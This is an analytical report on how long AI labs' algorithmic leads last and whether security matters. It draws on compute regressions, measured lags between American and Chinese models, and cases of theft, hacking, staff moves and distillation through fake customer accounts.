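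If OpenAI's allegation is true, OpenAI might have caught the copying by watching for accounts that send questions in bulk. DeepSeek could then have lost some useful training data, but it probably could still have built R1. Other companies have since accused Chinese labs of distillation on a much larger scale.

Keeping o1 internal was the measure most likely to have extended OpenAI's lead. DeepSeek would have lacked the proof that the approach worked, which Hendrycks and Altman both considered so important. But OpenAI would have given up sales and user feedback. It might not have gained much time either, because DeepSeek already had GRPO and would soon have V3-Base. Google or another lab could also have released a reasoning model first and provided the same proof.

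### How much one case can show

People who doubt the value of secrecy can point out that OpenAI had worked on the method for years, said little about how it worked and hid the model's reasoning, yet a small company matched the model in about four months. Even counting from the first reports of Q*, the secret lasted little more than a year, and weak base models at other labs may account for much of that time. Skeptics can argue that if a secret as useful as perhaps ten times the compute lasts only months, the years of accumulated advantage Aschenbrenner describes look unlikely.

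Defenders of tighter security can reply that almost everything about this case favored the follower. The idea could be stated briefly, OpenAI had published parts of it, and a product had shown that it worked. Three months before o1-preview came out, Aschenbrenner had called the labs' security close to nonexistent, so the episode can't show what good security would have achieved.

DeepSeek's timing was also favorable. Amodei argued that R1 was probably very cheap to produce once V3 existed, because the new kind of training was still at a small scale. He expected the number of companies able to make competitive reasoning models to shrink quickly as the leaders spent more. A participant at a closed-door meeting in China in January 2025 estimated that followers need about a tenth of the leader's compute, and said that methods that improve efficiency on 2,000 chips may not work on 10,000, where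 keeping the system stable matters more. R1 provides little evidence of how long it takes to rediscover such knowledge.

R1's limits also support this reply. It couldn't use tools such as search engines and calculators. It was not much better than DeepSeek's conventional model at software engineering, because testing each attempt took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. These limits came more from slow engineering work than from a missing idea, and a lab's private software and experience might give it a longer lead in that kind of work.

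Both sides have a point, but about different kinds of secrets. The episode is good evidence that lab security adds little once a compact idea is visible in a product and several rivals have strong base models. It provides almost no evidence about complex training systems or methods that a lab uses only internally. It also doesn't show how much leaks mattered compared with rediscovery, because OpenAI's rivals had the rumors, the announcement and the product before any of them released a comparable model.

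Amodei's argument about timing is easier to test. If R1 was possible only because reasoning models were new and cheap to train, Chinese labs should have fallen well behind as training budgets grew. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months for 2026, somewhat longer than the four months between o1-preview and R1. Its estimate covers many skills rather than one, and distillation may be part of the reason the gap is short. Still, a gap of that size doesn't look like the rapid separation Amodei expected.

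## What measured gaps between developers show

Researchers have used the public test scores and release dates of hundreds of language models to estimate how much a developer's own methods improve its models and how many months its followers trail. These estimates can indicate how large algorithmic leads usually are, which a single episode can't.

### A regression on 809 models

To find out whether leading developers have a "secret sauce", Mertens and colleagues collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they matched a test score with an estimate of training compute. The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, with a correction for lucky guesses. For compute, they used the standard formula of six operations per adjustable number per token. They then fitted this equation:

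log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. With these numbers, ten times more compute raises a model's accuracy from 50 percent to about 69 percent. The period effect is the progress shared by the whole field, the developer effect is a company's own advantage, and the remainder is what is specific to one model.

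Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising ten to the result converts it to a compute multiplier. Microsoft's effect of 1.41 is equivalent to about 60x relative to small developers, while DeepSeek's 0.28 is equivalent to 2.3x. Progress shared across developers was equivalent to 7.5x the compute between the earliest period, which ended in September 2023, and the latest, which began in July 2024. Efficiency also varies among models from the same company. After adjusting for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

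Compute accounts for most of the performance of frontier models. The best model of the earliest period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2 percent, and the best of the latest, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6 percent, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3. These gains were partly offset by a reduction of 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 had been by Meta's. On this accounting, compute explains 77 percent of Llama 2's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's, which the paper summarizes as 80 to 90 percent.

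Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without more compute than its rivals. They find that private methods matter more for making small models good than for staying ahead. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold, and individual developers' advantages contributed about as much to that drop as shared progress did.

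Secrets could still make up more than a tenth of a lab's lead, because the 88 percent describes how GPT-4.5 reached its score, not why it was ahead of a rival's model at the time. A secret worth a 5x increase in compute is small next to the roughly 5,000-fold growth in frontier compute over the sample, but it could account for the entire gap between two labs with equal compute.

### What the regression leaves out

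The estimates are least certain for the labs whose secrets people argue about. OpenAI's developer effect corresponds to about 10 times the efficiency of small developers, and Anthropic's to about 9 times, but neither is statistically distinguishable from no advantage. A rough 95 percent range for OpenAI, calculated from the paper's standard error, runs from one-fifth of small developers' efficiency to more than 500 times as much.

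The compute figures are a large part of the problem. Closed labs don't publish them, so Mertens and colleagues took estimates from a single website, LifeArchitect.ai. The figure for GPT-4.5 is 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, has a speculative estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's later model Grok 4, an eighth as much. If GPT-4.5 used that amount, compute contributed 2.2 to the rise instead of 2.9, other things equal. Compute would still account for most of the rise, and it remained the largest contributor when Mertens and colleagues dropped the website's estimates.

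The compute count for DeepSeek-V3 also appears to be wrong, and this error matters more here. The paper gives 10^25.8 operations, which is the formula's result if all 671 billion of the model's parameters are counted. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, so its actual training compute was roughly 18 times lower. The error makes an unusually efficient model look inefficient, so DeepSeek's 2.3x is probably too low. Estimates for closed models may contain the same error, so the regression can't show whether OpenAI was more efficient than DeepSeek.

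The formula also covers little beyond pretraining. It leaves out the compute used for a larger "teacher" model, for writing synthetic training text, and for the many attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the most efficient model from a major developer at the 15 percent mark, is a cut-down version of a larger Nvidia model, and its count of 10^21.4 operations covers the retraining but not the original model's training. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that other models had written. Some of the 60x advantage therefore comes from compute that the formula doesn't count.

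Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on how much compute those models use while answering. Their study therefore leaves out reasoning, the most valuable new method of the period. They report that when the ten models are included, progress at the frontier appears less dependent on scale.

The main results come from a single test, and a company can tune its models to do well on it. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with a set of hard mathematics problems, estimated shared progress rose from 7.5x to 11x, and the estimated spread between a company's own models rose from 41x to 186x.

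The regression gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole two and a half years, which is its most serious limit for the question of secrecy. Suppose a lab releases models at an even pace and has a tenfold advantage for six months, until others catch up, and none for the other 24. Averaged in logarithms over all 30 months, its advantage would be 1.6x (10^0.2). Leads that come and go would instead appear in the 41x spread, mixed with failed experiments, specialized models and data errors. Mertens and colleagues had too few models to let the developer effects change over time.

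### How far followers trail

Release dates give a more direct measure. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the time between the release of a follower's new model and the release of the first model from a leading company that scored at least as high. In June 2026 the best open model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, was GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu. It scored 51 on an index of hard tests, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and the 3.4-month gap doesn't measure how long the follower will take to reach that score, which nobody can know until it does.

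Several groups have published estimates of this kind of lag. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. That July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* 80,000 Hours published its estimate of China's lag in December.

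| Source | Followers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Open models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Chinese models, on dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

The followers manage this with far less hardware. China has about a sixteenth of America's computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

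It is hard to tell whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the lag of open models had widened slightly since October 2025, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate put it at three months. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed, after open models from most of 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months. The scores are too uncertain for differences of a month or two to mean much. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But its uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3 is wide enough that K2.6 could have been more than eight months behind GPT-5 or better than anything OpenAI had released. Errors in the index partly move all the models together, so the lag is less uncertain than that range suggests, but the uncertainty is still not small.

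Lags also depend on the kind of task. AISI gave models 70 short hacking problems, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models in a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and AISI estimates an expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it had fewer networks than problems, and a model may stall because it can't sustain a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill. Still, a rival that matches the leaders on short problems may be further behind on work that takes days.

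Public tests probably underestimate how far followers lag behind leading developers. *How far behind are open models?*, which includes data from the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, compared public tests with private ones whose questions developers can't see, and found that the public tests underestimated the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from outside hosting companies running open models badly, though the team tried to avoid this problem. If the same factor applies to China, its estimated lag of six and a half months would become about a year.

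A small gap in test scores can also make two developers look nearly equal when one is many months ahead. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in a state-owned newspaper, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. Scores on a test with a maximum eventually converge, but Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times more training compute under one standard scaling law. If the leader gets 95 percent of a test right and the follower gets 92 percent, the follower would need about 21 times more compute under that rule to cut its error rate from 8 percent to 5. Real tests don't follow the rule that neatly, but a 3-point gap near the top of a scale is compatible with a lead of a year.

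The gap may have grown since then. In a November 2026 analysis for Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. That figure describes a possible future gap, so it shouldn't replace the six and a half months.

### The leading American labs

The leading American labs are only weeks apart. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models within 14 days of each other. The models scored 155.3, 155.9 and 156.6 on Epoch AI's index, with uncertainty of several points either way. Meta reached 155.1 two months later.

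OpenAI also quickly matched a sudden jump in Anthropic's hacking ability. AISI says that two models in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking it had seen since it began testing in 2023. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks and GPT-5.5 was the second. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, so it was at most a few weeks behind. Chinese labs had still not matched the jump by the time of a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models badly at exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser.

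None of the American companies publishes its best methods, yet none gets far ahead. Their secrets may be worth little or spread almost at once, or the companies may hold different secrets of similar value. Suppose each of two labs has ten methods that the other lacks, and each method multiplies efficiency by 1.2. Neither lab has a lead, yet either could become 6.2 times as efficient by stealing the other's ten. A gap shows only the difference between what two labs know, so a small gap doesn't prove that their secrets are worthless to a thief.

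OpenAI and Anthropic are weeks apart, while Chinese labs are months behind, but the difference between these gaps doesn't show why. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar access to chips and recruit from the same pool of researchers in the same city, while Chinese labs lack both that access and that hiring pool.

### Models that labs keep to themselves

All these lags are measured from public release, but a lab's lead begins when it has the model. The true lag is the measured lag plus the months the leader held its model back, minus the months the follower held back its own. If the leader waits three months before release and the follower waits one, a measured lag of seven months means a true lag of nine.

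ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes this correction for China. It estimates that the American lead is about two months longer because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months, whereas Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. The figure is a personal estimate, since labs rarely say when they finished training. The choice of date can matter a lot. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, and released it on April 16, 2025, a gap of almost four months, which is as long as the whole lag that Epoch AI measured for open models.

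A month of lag also represents a larger capability gap than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose 90 percent faster from April 2024 onward than before. At the new pace, a developer four months behind has as much capability to make up as one nearly eight months behind had at the old pace.

### Turning a multiplier into months

The multipliers in the regression and the months in the comparisons of release dates are two ways of describing the same distance. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, it grows by g^t in t years. A follower that is a factor M behind reaches the leader's present level when g^t = M, so

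lag in years = ln(M)/ln(g)

Applied to Aschenbrenner's 10x to 100x, the formula gives very different answers for different growth rates:

| Multiplier | At 3x a year | At 15x a year | At 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 8 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 10x | 25 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 100x | 50 months | 20 months | 13 months |

The 3x rate comes from Ho and colleagues' study of pretraining and covers algorithms alone. Using this rate, the formula estimates how much of the field's research a secret is equivalent to. It also estimates how long a rival would need to make up for lacking the secret if its compute doesn't grow and its other algorithms improve at the usual pace. The estimate of 25 months may therefore be close to right for a lab cut off from new chips.

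Most rivals get more chips each year. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15x, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute reaches the leader's present level in 10 months. This combined rate is the right one for predicting the gap in release dates between two labs whose budgets grow alike. Other estimates of it are a little lower. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives roughly 10x a year, at which a tenfold advantage lasts 12 months.

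The 60x rate instead measures how quickly the training compute needed to reproduce a capability falls once somebody has it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets a series of capability levels and identifies, for each, the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. A line through each level's models shows how fast the required compute fell between 2023 and 2025. The average of these rates, weighted by the author's judgment, is about 60x a year, and the median is 16x. The author expected 20x for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 200x. At the rates in that interval, a tenfold advantage would last between 5 and 40 months.

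Some of the lines rest on very few models. One level gives 2x a year from two models released weeks apart, and another gives 30,000x from six. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result, since almost any later model would look efficient next to them. The author removed both and got an average of 44x and a median of 16x, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, because newer models may be better tuned to the tests and because the method doesn't count the compute that reasoning models use after training. But the critic also forecast that the compute needed for one recent DeepSeek result would fall about 13-fold within a year, which the author considered quite likely too. At that rate, a tenfold advantage lasts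 11 months.

Using a catch-up rate to argue that security is pointless would be circular, because the rate already reflects everything that helped followers in those years, including copying from products, published methods and any theft. If better security had stopped some of this, the rate would have been lower and the lead longer. The 3x rate also has this problem, because most of the methods behind it were public.

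The slower rates are nearly as uncertain as the fast ones. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published estimates for pretraining range from about 1.1x to 300x a year. The author's best guess, which includes later training stages, is 10x, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x. One common method assumes that all labs have equally good algorithms at any given date, although whether some labs have secret leads is the question here. Dropping that assumption might make the growth rate up to nine times slower. The author also suspects that much of the progress came from better training data rather than better methods. Followers can sometimes buy such data. ChinaTalk says vendors resell datasets and practice tasks for reinforcement learning at much lower prices a few months after the leading labs first buy them.

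People who disagree about how long a secret that gives a tenfold advantage will last may simply be assuming different rivals. An estimate of two years fits a rival with a fixed supply of chips and nothing to copy, while an estimate of seven months fits one that can draw on everything followers used between 2023 and 2025, and that probably has better luck than most of them had.

### Theft, copying and rediscovery in one number

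The formula can also be used to estimate what the gap with China should be if only chips mattered. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that 16 times more compute should put American labs about 13 months ahead, which implies growth of about 13x a year. The measured lead is only half as long, so something other than chips is reducing the gap by about six and a half months, which is equivalent to Chinese labs having four times their compute.

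The Institute for Progress attributes those months to distillation, but it had little direct evidence to calibrate the estimate. In principle, the measured gap equals the 13 months from compute, plus any American lead in methods, minus whatever Chinese labs gain by copying or theft. A gap of six and a half months could therefore mean that copying and theft are worth nine months and American methods are two and a half months ahead, or that copying and theft are worth four months and Chinese methods are two and a half months ahead. The compute figure could also be off, since American companies use many of their chips to serve customers rather than to train models.

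Interested parties can therefore interpret the same gap to suit themselves. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, says they are close behind because of distillation and loopholes in export controls, and that closing off both might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower end of that range is consistent with the 13 months expected from compute, but the upper end would require a further lead in chips or methods that no measurement has yet shown.

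Telling the routes apart would require one to close while the others stayed open. If American labs tightened their internal security and nothing else changed, a growing gap would be evidence that theft or talk had mattered. Ahmed describes a possible widening of the gap to nine months, but export controls and a crackdown on distillation are putting pressure on Chinese labs at the same time, so the widening couldn't be attributed to security alone.

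## What known thefts, leaks and copying campaigns show

Unlike a gap in test scores, individual cases can sometimes show how a follower caught up, because investigators or the companies themselves have traced what left a lab and by which route. The table lists the main public cases.

| Case | What left the lab | Route | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Files on AI supercomputers | An employee copied them | A jury found theft, and both sides are appealing |
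| OpenAI, early 2023 | Staff discussions of new technology | A hacker read an internal forum | Press report of an intrusion that OpenAI had disclosed to its staff |
| xAI, 2025 | Source code for a chatbot | Departing employees | Allegation; a judge dismissed the suit against OpenAI, and xAI is appealing |
| Anthropic, by February 2026 | 16 million exchanges with its model | Fake customer accounts | Allegation by Anthropic |

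### Google's supercomputer files

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential files about its AI supercomputers. He uploaded more than 2,000 pages of them to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine to train large models. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

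Meanwhile, in 2023, Ding founded Zhisuan, a start-up in China that proposed to develop systems for training large models. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In a document he circulated that November, the company claimed experience with Google's platform and wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

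The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, and the FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand, so for now the courts have found theft by an employee with a start-up to promote, but not espionage for a state. In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing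 too, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

A small start-up without a large computing cluster would find it hard to rediscover the software for one, but could also do little with a stolen copy. Ding's lawyers told the court that Zhisuan "is defunct". They had an interest in playing down the damage, but the government hasn't described much more damage. When the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies in October 2026, it accused Zhisuan of engaging in or benefiting from significant theft. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* mentions a Zhisuan software platform meant to help train AI models, but no model trained with it. MiraclePlus, a start-up investor that the State Department sanctioned for funding Zhisuan, denies investing in it. China's commerce ministry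 said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

Better security would probably have stopped Ding. He uploaded files to an outside account for about a year, and prosecutors charged him 22 months after the first upload. They said he had an intern use his Google badge to make it seem he was in the office while he was in China. His lawyers argued that a wide range of Google's employees and contractors had access to much of the material, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury didn't accept this argument, but if it's true, Google could have reduced the risk by letting fewer people read the files.

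These measures work against bulk copying. The same article reports that Ding copied 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. The Justice Department's press release gives a far lower total, but on either count he copied a lot of material to get a much smaller amount that was valuable. An employee passing on a method that fits into a sentence would not have needed to upload anything.

### OpenAI's internal forum

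The intrusion at OpenAI came closer to the secrets that Aschenbrenner worries about. Cade Metz of The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but didn't reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models.

OpenAI executives told the staff and the board about the hack in April 2023. They didn't tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they didn't tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Aschenbrenner, then an employee, later sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets.

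Nobody has published what the hacker read or shown that any of it reached another developer. If it did reach a Chinese lab, the effect was not large, since Yi-Large was still released more than a year after GPT-4.

Ordinary security would also have helped most clearly in this case. A lab that puts its best defenses around its model weights can still lose a method if an outsider reads a discussion of it. Protecting the forum would have done little to slow OpenAI's research, unlike a rule against researchers discussing their work with each other.

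### Researchers who change labs

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had planned to join OpenAI. xAI alleged that Li had admitted stealing trade secrets about its chatbot Grok to take with him. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that eight former employees had taken source code and other confidential information when they left to work there.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI in February 2026. Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft* quotes her finding that xAI had alleged no facts indicating that OpenAI induced anyone to steal, or that the former xAI employees used stolen secrets once they worked at OpenAI. xAI filed a revised complaint in March, which relied partly on how OpenAI had recruited Li. Lin dismissed that in June. She found that xAI had failed to show that Li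 disclosed its secrets in a presentation he gave to OpenAI during recruitment, and she called further attempts "futile", according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI took the case to a federal appeals court in July.

At this stage a judge asks only whether the claims would make OpenAI liable if they were true. The rulings therefore don't settle whether Li took xAI's code, which is the subject of a separate suit against him. Sarah Tishler, a commercial litigator at Beck Reed Riden, told Ars Technica that an official finding of theft would shift the case against OpenAI to what the company knew and when. But even if xAI's account is true, it isn't an example of a follower catching up with a leader, because OpenAI's models in 2025 were at least as strong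 as xAI's.

Lin's second ruling also shows how little the law can do about knowledge that people carry in their heads. She considered it routine for OpenAI to ask Li about his past projects. If xAI were right, she wrote, employers would risk liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. xAI could have monitored its code repositories more closely, but that would not have stopped a former engineer from describing his work in general terms, which may be enough to pass on a compact idea.

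Most moves between labs never lead to a lawsuit. Jacob Coxon spent three years in research at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, Huamani (2026) reports. He worked on pretraining, and he could have arrived at Anthropic knowing which OpenAI experiments had produced disappointing results without breaking any confidentiality agreement.

Meta is the best candidate for a lab that closed a gap by hiring its rivals' staff. Its Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many people who tried it. Meta then set up exclusive new teams and poached researchers from OpenAI and Google to join them, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 144* (November 2025). By April 2026 it had almost caught up with the three leading labs on Epoch AI's index.

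The order of events fits the idea that the newcomers brought their old employers' methods with them, but it fits other explanations just as well. Meta was spending more than $100 billion on AI at the time, and people good enough to poach would have improved its models even if they had forgotten everything specific to OpenAI. No outsider can separate these effects, and perhaps nobody inside Meta can. Either way, OpenAI and Google could not have prevented the moves through tighter security, only by paying people more to stay.

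### Copying through the product

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude. The campaign, the largest that a lab has described, involved no break-in or disloyal employee. poweredbyai.app's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of mining Claude* puts it at more than 24,000 fake accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic said the labs targeted Claude's most distinctive abilities, which it listed as agentic reasoning (working through a task over many steps), tool use and coding. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also accused the labs of getting around its geographic blocks.

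Other accusations followed the same pattern. OpenAI had already made such an allegation about DeepSeek's R1, and that February it told members of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek was using distillation to mimic OpenAI's products. By mid-2026 Anthropic had also accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting capabilities, according to a headline linked by the podcast Security Conversations. The White House then made its accusation about Moonshot's K3.

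Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, compared distillation to copying a classmate's homework and said the Chinese can never overtake that way, because a copier can't get a better grade than the person he copied from. China responded, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, that distillation is common in the AI industry. The technique is common, but Anthropic's complaint is that competitors used false accounts to distill its models in violation of its terms. Fortune noted that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion in September 2025 to settle a suit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The settlement may weaken Anthropic's moral position, but it isn't evidence about whether competitors copied its models.

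Outsiders can't check the accusations, because only Anthropic and OpenAI have the account records. Both companies compete with the labs they accuse. Anthropic also wants tighter controls on chip exports, and it made its accusation while the United States was debating them. But the accusations include specific figures, and a company that made up a figure like 24,000 accounts would run a considerable risk of being caught.

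It is harder to say how much the copying helped. The abilities Anthropic listed overlap closely with R1's weaknesses, tool use and software engineering. Leaders had seemed likely to keep a longer lead in these areas because the engineering work is slow. A follower that can collect millions of good examples from somebody else's product can skip some of that work without learning how the leader did it. Anthropic counted about three times as many exchanges as the number of attempts R1-Zero made in its whole training.

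But nobody has published a comparison of the three labs' models with and without the copied data, so even if the allegation is entirely true, we can't tell how many months the copying saved them. Bessent's homework comparison, which resembles Amodei's view that distillation brings a follower close to the leader but not level, doesn't settle this either. However, a lab can copy from several models with different strengths and keep improving the result with reinforcement learning, which doesn't require a teacher model.

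### Controls on customers

Moving all of Anthropic's researchers into a guarded building would not have affected these accounts. To stop them, a lab has to control who uses its product. It can check new customers' identities, limit how much each customer uses, and look for groups of accounts that appear to be run by one organization.

Copying campaigns are difficult to detect because the copiers look like customers. Anthropic's figures work out at about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Suppose 24,000 of a company's 10 million accounts are fake, and a test catches all of them but also flags 1 percent of the honest accounts. The test will flag about 100,000 honest customers, or about four for every fake account. The company can investigate flagged accounts before closing them, but that takes staff and time, and the copier can open new accounts in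 the meantime.

Monitoring can also alienate honest customers. In July 2026 Anthropic faced criticism over reports that Claude included hidden markers aimed at Chinese users. *Anthropic AI controversy raises cyber trust concerns* (Tarre, 2026) describes claims that parts of the product behaved like spyware, identifying requests from China or treating them differently. Whether or not those claims are true, they show that a lab that looks for copiers in secret risks losing its customers' trust.

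Protection against copying also depends on the weakest lab, as it does for a secret that several labs share. A copier shut out by Anthropic can turn to OpenAI or Google, whose models are about as good. Anthropic called for "rapid, coordinated action" by companies and governments, which is in its own interest but also makes sense given this problem.

Treating all these routes as one problem tends to lead to the wrong remedy. Coalition Systems, which builds secure communications systems, published an opinion article in The Cipher Brief in 2026 that treats the Ding case, thefts of Americans' personal data and distillation as parts of a single Chinese strategy. It recommends moving companies' messages and files onto hardened networks, which might have protected OpenAI's forum but would have done nothing about the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic was serving as customers.

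### Jacob Coxon's 90 percent

In October 2026 Coxon told the podcaster Patrick Bet-David he was 90 percent sure that China already had spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that an American lead is of little use if China can steal the latest advances and catch up whenever it likes. He also called for stricter vetting, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*.

He published no evidence, according to World Journal's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, called the claim really irresponsible. Such a claim is concerning partly because it puts so many people under suspicion. The think tank MacroPolo found that researchers from China made up 38 percent of top AI researchers working in the United States, slightly more than Americans.

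Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026) gives more of the interview. Coxon refused to name anyone, said he didn't want a witch hunt, and admitted he was no expert on security procedures. He also said that people inside the labs talk about spies, sometimes as a joke. So his 90% figure seems to rest on general reasoning and office talk rather than on something he saw.

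General reasoning can support a figure like that without implying very much. Suppose the two companies together employ 5,000 people, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of working for Chinese intelligence. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^5,000 = 92 percent

Someone could therefore share Coxon's confidence and still expect only two or three spies, who might work in sales or otherwise lack access to training methods. The value of tighter security depends on what spies can reach, but Coxon addressed only whether they are present.

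He also claims that China can catch up at any moment, which is hard to reconcile with Chinese models having stayed months behind. He could reply that Chinese labs have the methods but lack the chips. The size of the gap can't show whether he is right, since Chinese labs could also narrow it without theft, through their own research or by copying from rivals' products.

### Why the missing case is weak evidence

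No public case ties a stolen training method to a rival's model, but that doesn't show that such thefts are rare. For a case to become public, the lab has to notice the theft, somebody has to disclose it, and somebody has to connect it with a particular model. A theft is difficult to notice when the thief was allowed to know the method and could carry it out in his head. A lab that does notice may not tell the public, and OpenAI kept an intrusion into its systems secret for more than a year. Connecting the theft with a model is also difficult because the model's developer may not have published its data or its full recipe.

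Some invented numbers illustrate why the absence of public cases is weak evidence that no thefts occurred. Suppose that spies have stolen ten valuable methods, and that each theft has a 5 percent chance of becoming a proven public case within a few years. The chance that none has become public is 0.95^10, or 60 percent. If ten thefts and no thefts seemed equally likely at first, seeing no public case would lower the probability of ten thefts only from 50 to 37 percent. If each theft had a 20 percent chance of becoming a proven public case, that probability would fall to 10 percent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends almost entirely on how often thefts become proven public cases, which nobody knows.

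The known cases are also unrepresentative. Ding left a year of uploads behind him, and the accounts that Anthropic accuses of copying left 16 million exchanges on its servers. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organizations, which it could see because the attackers were using its product. Hackers who use their own tools, or an employee who repeats an idea over dinner, leave much less evidence for the victim to find. Thefts that involve bulky files or enormous numbers of questions may stand out in the public record because companies can detect them, rather than because thieves prefer them.

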